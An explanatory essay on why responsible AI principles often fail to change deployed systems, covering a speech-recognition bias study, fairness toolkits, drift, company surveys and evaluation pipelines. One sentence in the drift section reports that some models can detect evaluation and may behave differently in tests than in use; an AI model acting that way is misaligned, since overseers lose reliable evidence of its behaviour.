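# Responsible AI policy and engineering practice: can continuous evaluation close the gap?

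## What are responsible AI policy, engineering practice and continuous evaluation?

Responsible AI is the effort to make AI systems fair, safe, transparent, private and accountable. The term also covers the staff, rules and tools that organisations devote to it. Organisations usually write down their aims as principles, such as "treat people fairly". Engineering practice is the routine work of collecting data, training and testing models, and releasing new versions. The principles often have little effect on this work. *Challenges of responsible AI in practice* (Sadek, Kallina and colleagues, 2024) reviews published criticism of responsible AI guidelines and concludes that the guidelines "currently fail to impact practice".

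One proposed remedy is continuous evaluation, the repeated and mostly automated measurement of an AI system before each release and during use. An organisation that adopts it picks a measurement for each principle and lets a bad result block or reverse a release. Whether that can work depends partly on the software and partly on who makes decisions in the organisation.

### From a fairness principle to a speech recogniser

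Microsoft adopted its AI principles in 2018, a year after it set up an internal committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts to help write them. Sadek and colleagues quote the fairness principle as "AI systems should treat all people fairly." Microsoft also had a speech-to-text product. For the principle to affect that product, someone has to decide which speakers might get worse transcripts and how to measure "worse", then collect recordings of those speakers and run the software on them. Someone also has to set a limit for the results, and a person needs the authority to hold the product back when they exceed it. The team has to repeat this work later because both the software and its users change.

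In 2020 a group of outsiders did the measuring. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, took recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers, matched the clips by length and by the speaker's age and gender, and ran them through commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They needed a metric, meaning a defined quantity, computed from a system's behaviour, that stands for a principle or part of one. They used the word error rate:

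WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here N is the number of words in a human expert's transcript, and S, D and I are the numbers of words that the machine substituted, deleted and inserted. Even Microsoft's system, the best of the five overall, had an error rate of 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers. The five-system averages were 0.35 and 0.19. The difference was much larger among the worst transcripts. Averaged over the five systems, 23% of the clips from Black speakers had an error rate above 0.5, compared with 1.6% of the clips from white speakers.

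Microsoft (2022) later wrote that the study had led it to review its own procedures, and that its testing before release "had not accounted satisfactorily for the rich diversity of speech". The company hired a sociolinguist and began collecting more varied recordings. It also set out steps for its other product teams in the second version of its internal rulebook, the *Responsible AI Standard* (2022). Under the standard's goal on quality of service, a team must identify the demographic groups at risk of worse service and choose metrics. For each metric, the team records any minimum level that every group should reach and the largest difference between groups that it will accept. It then tests the system, reworks the design where results for a group fall short, decides how often to repeat the evaluation, and tells customers about the gaps that remain.

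Microsoft lets the team choose the numbers. The 2020 system had a difference of twelve errors per hundred words, so it would have failed if the team had set the largest acceptable difference at five and passed if the team had set it at fifteen.

Microsoft's 2022 account contains no error rates from after the repair work, so a reader can't tell whether the gap between speakers narrowed. The gap persisted elsewhere. *Decoding disparities*, a comparison of speech systems on conversations between home-care patients and nurses, found that two Amazon systems and OpenAI's speech model Whisper all did better with white patients. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of the research, found consistently higher error rates for speakers of African American English, though the studies it cites on this point date from 2020 to 2022.

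### Principles, toolkits and standards since 2016

Many companies besides Microsoft adopted AI principles, including Google, which also published its own in 2018. According to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025), by the US privacy organisation EPIC, Google developed them after an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense. Google listed seven objectives and four kinds of application that it would not pursue, including weapons, and called the list "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It also promised to monitor AI technologies after deployment "in appropriate cases", so the idea of measuring systems in use is about as old as the principles. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) reported that more than 10,000 employees had taken training on unfair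 bias, but this figure counts attendance and gives little information about the products.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. It describes them as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and they now have 47 adherents. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 sets of AI principles or guidelines, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency came up in 73 of the documents, justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm and taking responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The documents also agreed less than these counts suggest, because they used the same words to mean different things. Under justice, for example, some guidelines dealt with bias in datasets and others with a right to appeal against a decision.

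Software for the engineers arrived at almost the same time. In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) released a free IBM toolkit whose stated purpose was to move fairness research into industrial use. It offered more than 71 metrics for detecting bias and nine algorithms for reducing it, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), but engineers still had to choose among them. Microsoft Research started a similar toolkit, Fairlearn, and the company later put several such tools on one screen, reasoning in *Building AI responsibly from research to practice* that "principles are only a starting point". Documentation developed alongside the software. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed a standard report to accompany each model, with results for separate groups of people as well as overall scores. Internal company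 standards came next, and Microsoft's first version dates from autumn 2019.

These early tools suited systems that choose among a few possible outputs, such as approving or refusing a loan, where a team can count the approvals in each group. Generative AI, which spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, writes free text, and the same question can produce a different answer each time. A team can't check every possible answer, but it can label a sample of outputs as acceptable or not and compute a defect rate, the share of sampled outputs that break a stated rule. Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, so teams often use a model judge, a language model that labels another system's outputs. The lower cost makes it practical to repeat the measurement with every new version. The OECD also revised its principles in 2024 with generative AI in mind.

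Practice inside companies seems to have become more regular. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of the people who do this work. In the early studies, fairness testing was improvised and often began with one determined employee or a public scandal. In studies after 2023, many practitioners described established procedures, and some employers considered good documentation for continuous evaluation when judging staff performance. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research. A bigger limitation is that 106 of the 161 studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review is much stronger evidence that work routines changed than that the resulting systems became fairer.

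### How an AI product is built, released and updated

A team usually begins with a model, which it either trains on collected data or licenses from another company. It adds an interface, filters for unwanted content and, for a chatbot, standing instructions. It then tests the product and releases it, often to a small share of users first, then to everyone if nothing goes wrong. A few weeks later the next version is ready, and the team repeats the process.

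Engineers have automated much of this cycle. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, traces this automation to DevOps, a way of working that software developers were settling on by 2008, in which automated tests run throughout development and operation. MLOps, short for machine learning operations, applies the same approach to systems that learn from data. Ordinary software mostly changes its behaviour when someone edits the code, but a learned model also changes when someone retrains it on different data. MLOps teams therefore keep old versions of data and models as well as code, rerun their tests after each change, watch the live system, and keep the previous version ready to restore. Many also have release gates, which are checks that a new version must pass before they can deploy it. These usually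 cover things like crashes, speed and accuracy. Continuous evaluation adds fairness or safety to the existing checks, which is much of its appeal to engineers.

Why keep measuring after release, if the product passed? The speech recogniser gives a simple answer. Suppose it makes errors at the 2020 rates, and that Black speakers supply a tenth of the words it hears and white speakers the rest (the shares are invented). Its overall error rate is

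0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.162

Now the product catches on with new customers, and the share rises to three tenths:

0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.186

Overall errors have risen by about 15%, although the model has not changed. This is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that can make earlier test results out of date. The first sum also shows how an average can hide worse results for one group. At 0.162, the product looks nearly as good as it is for white speakers, so a team that watched only that number would have little reason to investigate further.

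Drift has other causes. Slang and pronunciation change, a supplier updates the underlying model, an engineer rewrites the chatbot's instructions, or people use a product in ways its makers never tested. A separate problem is that researchers have found models that can detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests than in use (Rao et al.).

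Offline evaluation is testing on prepared inputs before the system reaches users. It is easier than production monitoring, which means measuring a system's inputs, outputs and effects while people are using it. In offline evaluation, the team controls the inputs and can know the right answers. Koenecke and colleagues, for example, had human transcripts for every clip and knew which speakers were Black. A team monitoring speech recognition in production has neither advantage. Nobody has transcribed the customers' speech, so the team has to pay people to transcribe a sample or use a rough substitute, such as how often users correct the text. The team also may not know its customers' race, and some industries have limits on collecting that information, as Deng and colleagues note of finance. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds, ranging from whether the service stays up, which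 engineers have measured for decades, to whether the system promotes "human flourishing", which it is far from obvious how to measure.

An audit examines a system against stated criteria at a particular time, usually with people from outside the team that built it doing the work. The 2020 speech study was in effect an audit, though no company had commissioned it. A dashboard displays current metrics for engineers, managers or outsiders. Its figures come from evaluation and monitoring, so it is only as reliable as they are.

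### Two explanations of the gap

Supporters of continuous evaluation argue that it turns principles such as "treat all people fairly" into requirements engineers can test, such as "no group's error rate may exceed another's by more than 0.05". Engineers can then see the next morning whether yesterday's change made things worse. Managers choosing a launch date already have figures for cost, speed and sales, and without one for fairness they have only somebody's worry to weigh against them. If the company publishes its results or lets others compute them, customers and regulators can also check whether it kept its word. Repeating the measurements keeps this information current for all of these groups. The argument depends on construct validity, the degree to which a metric captures the concept behind it. But supporters can accept that every metric is imperfect and still argue that an organisation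 without any metrics is guessing.

Some evidence supports this side. Sadek and colleagues list the difficulty of finding workable metrics as one of five main reasons guidelines fail to affect practice. In the speech case, Microsoft had had its principle for about two years when, by its own account, a published measurement led it to re-examine its testing.

A rival view is that the gap comes from power and incentives, which measurement does not change. Companies reward people for shipping products. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, more than 120 mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. In many of them, practitioners describe resistance from leadership when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for formal policy and daily work running separately inside an organisation. On this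 view, a metric can be decoupled as easily as a principle, because the company it is supposed to bind also picks the metric, sets the limit and decides what happens when a product misses it. In 2019, Jobin and colleagues wrote that technical expertise could hardly close the gap between principles and practice.

In February 2025, Google dropped two of its best-known commitments, not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance, as reported in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, replaced the old principles with three broad tenets and also described the company's progress on evaluations and on measuring risk. It is hard to see what metric could have prevented the change, since Google chose to drop the commitments and had not failed to measure whether it was keeping them.

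Supporters can answer that measurement changes incentives, because a known gap is harder to ignore than a suspected one. They may be right, but the two claims lead to different predictions. If ignorance is the main problem, a new metric should change a product even when nobody outside the company is watching, whereas if incentives are the main problem, it should matter only once someone who can penalize the company uses it. The speech recognition case fits either explanation. Word error rate was already a standard measure in 2020, so what was missing seems to have been a decision to compute it separately for Black and white speakers. Koenecke and colleagues did so for Microsoft's system, but they also named the company when they published the result.

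## Why do written principles so often fail to change deployed systems?

Ignorance and weak incentives could each explain the speech recognition case. Research on other companies adds more causes, including vague principles, missing skills, ethics staff who can't stop a release, and software from outside suppliers. Most of this research consists of interviews with people who work on responsible AI, so it matters how strong that evidence is.

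### One experiment, many interviews and a survey

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, changes developers' decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the US to imagine starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the backbone was the ACM code, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text.

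Everyone then worked through 11 dilemmas, seven of which the researchers had adapted from posts on a forum for programmers. In one, the developer could download data onto a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics chose the hard drive, as did six of the 56 who hadn't. Across all 11 dilemmas, McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups, for students or for professionals.

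With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the code shifted the answers to a question by roughly 27 percentage points or more. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code and 50% of those without it chose the same option, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions tested. The comparison group had read a reminder about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague one. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no effect.

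A news story may have influenced the students more than the code of ethics did. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an inspection. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write software that evades a test. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. The researchers didn't randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, so the students who mentioned it may have differed in other ways too.

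Experiments like this are rare. Deng and colleagues found only two among the 161 studies they reviewed, most of which relied on interviews. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched several databases by keyword, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed work, published up to August 2025, that gathered evidence from people in industry. At least 120 of the papers mention low priority, more than 120 report that the people doing the work lack expertise or training, and more than 100 report that the available guidance is too abstract to apply.

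These figures count the papers that mention a problem, so they don't show how many companies have it or how much it affects their products. The interview studies had 27 participants on average, and people who volunteer to talk about responsible AI are probably more committed to it, and more frustrated, than their colleagues. They may also be quick to blame management. Researchers have concentrated on engineers, responsible AI specialists and designers, and have heard much less from executives, who might give a different account. About four in five of the studies included participants from the US, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to generative AI.

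Deng and colleagues also found real improvement. Before 2022, many participants had never heard of the fairness toolkits that researchers showed them, but since 2023 many have already been using such tools and adapting them to their own work. Some companies have set up oversight boards, made checklists compulsory, or required AI tools to meet risk thresholds before deployment. In one of the better comparisons over time, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. But complaints that this work gets low priority appear throughout the papers from 2019 to 2025. My best reading is that companies do much more of this work than they used to, but still tend to put the launch date first when the two conflict.

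In September 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY published a survey of senior AI executives and concluded that companies' controls were not keeping pace with their deployment of AI (EY, 2026). *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, a summary by an adviser on AI governance, reports that EY questioned 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion (Neely, 2026). Of these, 98% reported a formal AI governance policy, and 47% acknowledged that their company had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* gives the same 47% figure (Gonzalez, 2026). At least 45% of the respondents must therefore work at companies that have had a formal policy and have also bypassed governance.

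The 47% doesn't show how often policies fail, because it counts a single bypass the same as repeated ones. The respondents had some reason to understate the problem, since they were describing failures at their own companies. EY has an interest in overstating it, because it sells assurance (paid checks on things like a company's accounts and controls), and weak controls are good for that business. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) presents the survey on EY's behalf, and McLain is deputy leader for AI in the firm's assurance practice in the Americas. The survey found that 92% of formal assurance reviews turned up problems, which may be true but also helps EY sell such reviews.

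### Abstract and conflicting principles

The principle "Treat all people fairly" gives an engineer little guidance. According to Deng and colleagues, a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe found that organisations struggled to apply large technology companies' published guidelines, mostly because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. Practitioners in several studies from 2024 and 2025 had the same trouble with their own employers' policies.

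Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because medicine has vague principles too. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that doctors have four things AI developers lack: a shared basic aim, which is the patient's health; a long professional history that shows what good conduct looks like; tested methods for turning principles into decisions; and legal and professional bodies that can hold them to account. On this account, "do no harm" works tolerably well in a hospital because of these supports, and a company doesn't gain them by copying the principle.

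Principles also conflict. To check whether its speech recogniser works as well for Black customers as for white ones, a team needs to know which customers are Black. But under a privacy principle, the team should collect as little personal information as it can. Fairness and privacy are both reasonable principles, and listing them doesn't settle which should give way.

Without a ranking, a lot depends on who makes the decision. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that asked practitioners to rank such concerns. Privacy came first in all four, which the reviewers attribute to privacy law, but fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in two surveys and lower in the other two. In one survey that also questioned the US public, practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public was more inclined to put safety and privacy ahead of other concerns. A team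 that follows its own judgement may therefore settle a conflict differently from how its users would.

### Missing skills, time and incentives

Even people whose job is responsible AI often lack the training for it. In interview studies from 2021 to 2025, practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits did not understand the difference between basic metrics such as disparate impact, which compares how often a system approves people from each group, and equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among those who qualify.

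Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans. In group A, 60 would repay, and the lender approves 48 of them. In group B, 40 would repay, and the lender approves 32 of them. It approves nobody else. By equal opportunity the lender is doing well:

48/60 = 32/40 = 80%

By disparate impact it is not, because group B's approval rate is only two thirds of group A's:

32% / 48% ≈ 0.67

A principle of fairness doesn't settle which test to use, so somebody who understands the tests has to choose. An engineer who doesn't know how two fairness tests differ can't explain to a manager why they give different results for the same product. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who applied every metric in a toolkit without knowing what any of them meant.

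Written principles fail partly because specialists struggle to explain their work to each other. Engineers often can't present fairness test results in a way that managers or lawyers can use, and people with backgrounds in law or ethics struggle to turn a policy into instructions for engineers. Generative AI seems to have made this worse. Practitioners now have to define a "fair" output for a system that can write almost anything about almost anyone, and non-technical staff in several studies found these systems harder to understand than earlier ones.

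Lack of time is another obstacle. People who test for fairness or privacy usually have to work within a schedule that a product team has already set. In two studies from 2024 and 2025, participants reported that unreasonable deadlines had hindered their work and that they had checked for bias only superficially when they could have gone deeper. The problem is worse at startups than at large companies. Startup staff often recognise that they should test for bias, but a firm that may soon run out of money can spare few resources for it.

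These shortages are tied to incentives, since a company that wanted more fairness specialists could usually hire some. Rakova and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed practitioners and described companies whose incentives didn't fit responsible AI work and whose decision-makers reacted mainly to outside pressure. Later research points in a similar direction. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which work on explaining a model's outputs gained support once managers could see that customers wanted it. They also found that companies often wrote policies and hired staff because they expected regulation, before any regulator could enforce it. Some of the 120 papers on missing skills and the 120 on low priority are therefore probably describing the same problem. For example, a team may have nobody who understands the metrics because the budget went to model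 development.

### Ethics staff without authority

Many companies have hired people to turn their principles into practice. Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, studied these workers and called them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for their ideas. Their companies were organised around product launches, and ethics rarely came first. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and raising a problem could put their position at risk. The workers also found ethics hard to quantify in companies that rewarded people for moving a metric. Continuous evaluation is supposed to fix this last problem.

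A year later, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) reached similar conclusions in *Minimum Viable Ethics*. The ethics professionals they interviewed had little authority over products and had to negotiate with the teams that did. They made progress by presenting their requests as preparation for regulation or as a form of quality assurance. This works only for concerns that fit those descriptions. A chatbot that gives wrong answers in Spanish is a quality problem, and a product team will probably agree to fix it. It is much harder to argue in those terms that the company shouldn't sell the chatbot to a particular customer.

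Figures on how many companies give such staff a veto are scarce. Quinn, in *Are Tech Leaders Prioritising AI Speed Over Safety?*, cites a March 2026 EY poll of 500 technology business leaders in which only half of the firms let ethics and governance leaders halt unsafe AI projects. EY's release (2026) put more emphasis on the 85% who ranked speed to market above "exhaustive" vetting, but that figure is less informative than it looks, since few managers would favour exhaustive vetting of anything. It is more worrying that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight, because leaders can't halt projects they haven't been told about.

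The Volkswagen case shows that knowing about a problem achieves little without the authority to fix it. McNamara and colleagues recount that software engineers at the company objected to management about the devices that cheated emissions tests, but did not go to the authorities. The company went on to pay some $30 billion in compensation. The engineers already knew enough to object, so better measurement of the pollution would probably not have helped them.

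Committees can lack authority, just as individuals can. Some researchers have proposed algorithm review boards, modelled on the boards that approve medical experiments, to bring outsiders into high-stakes decisions about AI. Deng and colleagues found that such boards remain fairly rare, and that existing ones often lack clear authority or a place in the normal development process.

### Components from suppliers

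Many companies that deploy AI did not build the model inside their product. For example, a small firm might sell a dictation app to hospitals and license the speech model from a larger company. If the app makes more errors for Black patients, the small firm may be able to discover this, but only the larger company can retrain the model. The larger company has no recordings from the hospitals and may not know about the problem. Both firms can sincerely hold a fairness principle without either being able to carry it out.

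Deng and colleagues' review describes the same split in the research. Developers of general-purpose models often lack data about real users, while application developers know little about the design decisions inside the models they use. Someone who wants to check a system for bias may find that a separate organisation holds the sensitive data. Cobbe and colleagues, whose 2023 work the review cites, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company can no longer see who decided what. Contracts could in principle require suppliers to share test results, but a small customer has little bargaining power over a large supplier.

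The review covers supply chains only briefly because few of the 161 studies examined them. This probably reflects the age of the studies more than the size of the problem. Unlike a company that trained its own loan model in 2019, a company that builds on somebody else's language model in 2026 does not control most of the process.

### Decoupling and ethics washing

Sociologists have also argued that a gap between principles and practice can be useful to an organisation. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them to. A school, hospital or company with the expected policies and departments looks legitimate, which helps it attract money and support. The policies may fit badly with the daily work, so the organisation decouples the two. Meyer and Rowan also predicted that decoupled organisations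 would avoid close inspection, since it would reveal the mismatch. If they were right, the companies with the widest gaps should be the least keen on continuous evaluation, or should adopt it in a form that reveals very little.

Deng and colleagues see a precedent in employment law, citing the legal scholar Lauren Edelman's study of how US companies responded to laws against discrimination. The laws were ambiguous, so companies set up personnel procedures to show that they were complying. Courts then accepted the procedures as evidence of good conduct, even where employees' treatment had not changed. Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy. Deng and colleagues suspect that responsible AI is starting to follow the same course, with roles, committees and documents that satisfy expectations but have little influence on what a company releases.

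Studies in finance, human resources and healthcare, where laws on privacy and discrimination already apply, found organisations that formally required fairness testing. These organisations rarely gave the task to anyone with the expertise to do it, or supported it systematically, and the testing remained largely improvised despite the requirement.

Ethics washing looks like decoupling from the outside, but the intent is different. The term usually means that a company adopts ethical commitments for appearance's sake without changing its priorities. Decoupling can happen without anyone being dishonest. An executive can approve a fairness policy in good faith, and a manager can assume that the engineers are following it while they are busy with a deadline. In ethics washing, somebody publishes the policy to look good, knowing that it will change nothing. Deng and colleagues cite studies of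 companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations.

Accusations of ethics washing are hard to prove without internal documents, because an outsider usually sees only a policy and an unchanged product, which could mean either that a sincere policy failed or that the policy was never meant to work. The difference still matters for the remedy, because an executive who wrongly believes the policy is working would want to see a measurement showing otherwise, while one who never meant it to work would prefer a metric that the product already passes.

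### Is "gap" the wrong picture?

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that people work out what a principle means while they build the system, largely through decisions about data and categories that they regard as technical. By the time anyone holds an ethics review, those decisions have already settled much of what the review is supposed to discuss. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore object to talk of a gap, which suggests that an organisation first has a clear principle and then fails to carry it out.

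Their evidence comes from 14 interviews, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, with people who design, evaluate or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. They chose this field because its people already share a strong ethical purpose. When researchers and charities that are trying to help victims of exploitation leave a system unchanged, profit is a less plausible explanation than it would be at a technology company, although some of the interviewees did work in commercial settings.

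Three interviewees disagreed sharply about privacy, though all of them could sign a statement that their organisation respects it. One, whom the paper calls N, works for an organisation that built a chatbot for people who may be victims. N's team assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, doesn't collect internet addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a quick-exit button. E, who investigates trafficking with data from the dark web, took privacy to mean securing the data already held, and thought that putting data protection above everything else hindered the cause. K, who builds tools for police and border agencies, accepted that linking personal data could help investigations, but thought that identifying individuals made a system far riskier and was willing to lose some investigative capability to avoid it.

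A developer can also choose a system's categories and measures while thinking only about accuracy, even when those choices affect who is investigated or given priority. Some proposed signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work or in ordinary job advertisements for migrants, so whoever chooses the signs a system searches for decides which innocent people the police may investigate. K pointed out that a scheme which gives priority only to women and children can never rate a man as highly vulnerable. Another interviewee warned that a rise in recorded cases may only mean that organisations assisted more people, rather than that there were more victims.

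The same thing can happen with a speech recogniser. Word error rate is measured against human transcripts, so someone has to decide whether transcribers should write "finna", a word from African American English, or replace it with "about to". If they replace it, a recogniser that transcribes the word correctly is penalised. The team's fairness metric would then include a judgement about whose English is correct, probably written in the transcribers' instructions.

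Do-Ngoc and Carmel's account of E, one of their interviewees, is particularly awkward for supporters of continuous evaluation. E had turned responsible AI into a routine of labelling, auditing and validating, which included spot checks for bias and checks on where the data came from. Do-Ngoc and Carmel regard these as meaningful safeguards, but object that they address whether the outputs are reliable and not whether anyone should be collecting this data or classifying these people. L, a technology developer, thought ethics was the responsibility of whoever applied the technology, and E thought the courts would eventually decide such questions.

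The study behind this objection is small, and its authors use it to develop theory without claiming that the results generalise. They heard participants' recollections and justifications, but did not watch them at work or interview any survivors. Some of the cases also look very much like gaps between principle and practice, because participants knew what they thought they should do but couldn't do it. D, who was building a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, concluded that doing it responsibly meant spending time with the people it would affect, but D's fellowship provided neither the money nor the contacts. C wished that survivors had been more involved in a project on corporate reporting.

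The paper seems to add a cause to the list more than replace it. "Gap" is a reasonable word when a speech recogniser makes far more errors for Black speakers than for white ones, because hardly anyone who accepts the fairness principle would defend that result. The word fits poorly when sincere people disagree about what the principle requires, since closing the gap would then mean first deciding whose version to use.

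### Which causes could better measurement address?

If every team had an accurate, free measure of its product's performance on any standard it chose, some of the causes above would mostly disappear. Teams would have to make vague principles specific in order to choose a standard. An automatic test would take little time from people on a tight schedule, and a specialist could set it up once for colleagues who don't know the mathematics. The dictation firm could find out how well its licensed model works for different patients. Ethics staff could bring figures to meetings, as everyone else there already does.

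For other causes, measurement would help but not be enough. It could show how much accuracy a team gives up for each gain in privacy, but someone would still have to decide whether the tradeoff was worth it. The dictation firm could send its results to the supplier or look for another supplier, but it couldn't repair the model itself. In a decoupled organisation, the results might reach an honest executive who had assumed that all was well, or they might go into a monthly report that nobody reads.

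Measurement would do little about a lack of authority, since someone who can't stop a release by arguing against it may not be able to stop it with data either. It would also do little to change incentives unless the results reach someone who can penalize the company for bad ones. It might even help a company engaged in ethics washing, which could publish the measurements that flatter it. A metric also can't correct the categories it depends on. For example, a trafficking detector could agree with its labels 99% of the time while those labels treated consenting sex workers as victims.

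In the EY survey, nearly half of the respondents worked at companies that had bypassed their governance process to meet a deadline. If a fairness test had been one more step in that process, they could have bypassed it too. Measurement also requires a company to collect recordings, pay transcribers and update the tests when the product changes, so it can address even the causes it is suited to only if the company gives the work enough priority to keep paying for it.

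## How does a measurement pipeline turn a principle into a number?

Suppose a fictional city benefits office runs a chatbot that answers questions about housing support, childcare subsidies and disability payments. One of the office's principles is "give people accurate advice". The office estimates that 1.9% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, and that the true rate is probably between 1.0% and 2.9%. To produce these figures, the staff had to decide what counts as a wrong answer, collect questions and answers, label the answers, correct for mistakes in the labels, and work out how far chance could have moved the result.

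### Defining a wrong answer

The chatbot could fail to be accurate in many ways. It might give last year's payment rate, leave out a deadline, or refuse a question it could have answered. Some of these failures cost people money and others only waste their time, so the office has to choose which harm to measure. Suppose the office chooses advice that could lead someone to miss a payment they qualify for, or to claim one they would later have to repay.

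That is still too loose for anyone to label consistently. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a sequence from political science to this problem. The sequence starts with a background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word like "accurate". Systematization narrows this to an explicit definition in terms of things an observer could see. Operationalization then turns the definition into instruments, such as labelling instructions, classifiers and rules for adding up the labels. Applying the instruments to data produces the measurements.

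The main example is text that demeans social groups. The first step is to choose some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The second is to find patterns in research on language that demean a group, such as equating it with an animal or a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs in an output is an indicator, and the sum of the indicators is the measurement. The choice of who should do the counting comes only after this. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups know things that outsiders don't, and crowdworkers are cheap but may need more training.

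| Level | Demeaning text | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Every way a text might demean any group | Every way advice might be inaccurate |
| Systematized concept | Listed patterns, for three chosen groups | A statement on eligibility, amounts or deadlines that contradicts the current rules, or omits a condition that changes what the person should do |
| Instruments | Guidelines, trained annotators, a rule for adding counts | Labelling instructions, the rulebook, a model judge, a formula for the defect rate |
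| Measurements | Count of patterns in each output | 60 of 2,000 answers flagged |

Keeping the definition separate from the instruments lets people who can't read code debate the definition. A benefits adviser might point out that "you may qualify" is true of almost everyone and helps nobody, and the team could then add vague answers to the definition. Wallach and colleagues expect some of this revision, since a team often discovers that it lacks the resources to measure what it first intended. They also want teams to check whether the finished instrument captures the concept, which is a separate task from calculating the statistics below.

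Writing a good definition is slow, and teams often skip it. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could write a first draft. The drafts consisted of sentence patterns with blanks and a list of defined values for each blank. In the chatbot's case, a pattern might be "the answer gives a wrong [amount, deadline or condition] for [benefit]". The researchers simply asked o3 for a draft in one version of the experiment, and in a more elaborate version they also had it search the literature, simulate a panel of experts and criticise its own work.

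Two human experts then graded the drafts, taking about 15 hours each. For hate-based rhetoric, both AI drafts scored 1 out of 5 for clarity, as did a version the researchers converted by hand from a published paper. One draft defined its target groups with a list of characteristics but left some of them out of the values a labeller could choose. For digital empathy, the simple draft scored 4 for clarity and the elaborate one scored 1. Both experts were co-authors, and the study didn't test whether the drafts led to better labels. I expect a draft like this would save the benefits office some time, but someone who knows benefits law would have to fix it.

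### Building test questions and conversations

The office also needs questions to ask the chatbot. It could reuse questions from its logs, have advisers write some, or have a language model play a claimant. The logs show what people usually ask, but they may contain few of the rare questions where a mistake would do the most harm. The office therefore has to record where its questions came from, because an error rate on difficult questions written by advisers isn't an estimate of the error rate on the public's questions.

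*A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft system that automated much of this work. Experts wrote templates for imaginary users, and software filled in names and topics. OpenAI's GPT-4 then played the user in conversations with the system under test. One template told it to play somebody who had read about a topic and wanted to know more. GPT-4 also labelled the conversations according to the experts' guidelines to produce a defect rate. For violent content, for example, the experts might write a severity scale from 1 to 10 and count anything from 7 upwards as a defect.

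Magooda and colleagues tried this on three unnamed models. One leaked protected material from songs in 45.8% of samples, compared with 17.9% for each of the others. The other two also matched each other on books and on news, which the team took as a hint that their tests might be too crude to tell the models apart. They cautioned that a defect rate of 0% would mean only that a system had failed none of the tests in the set.

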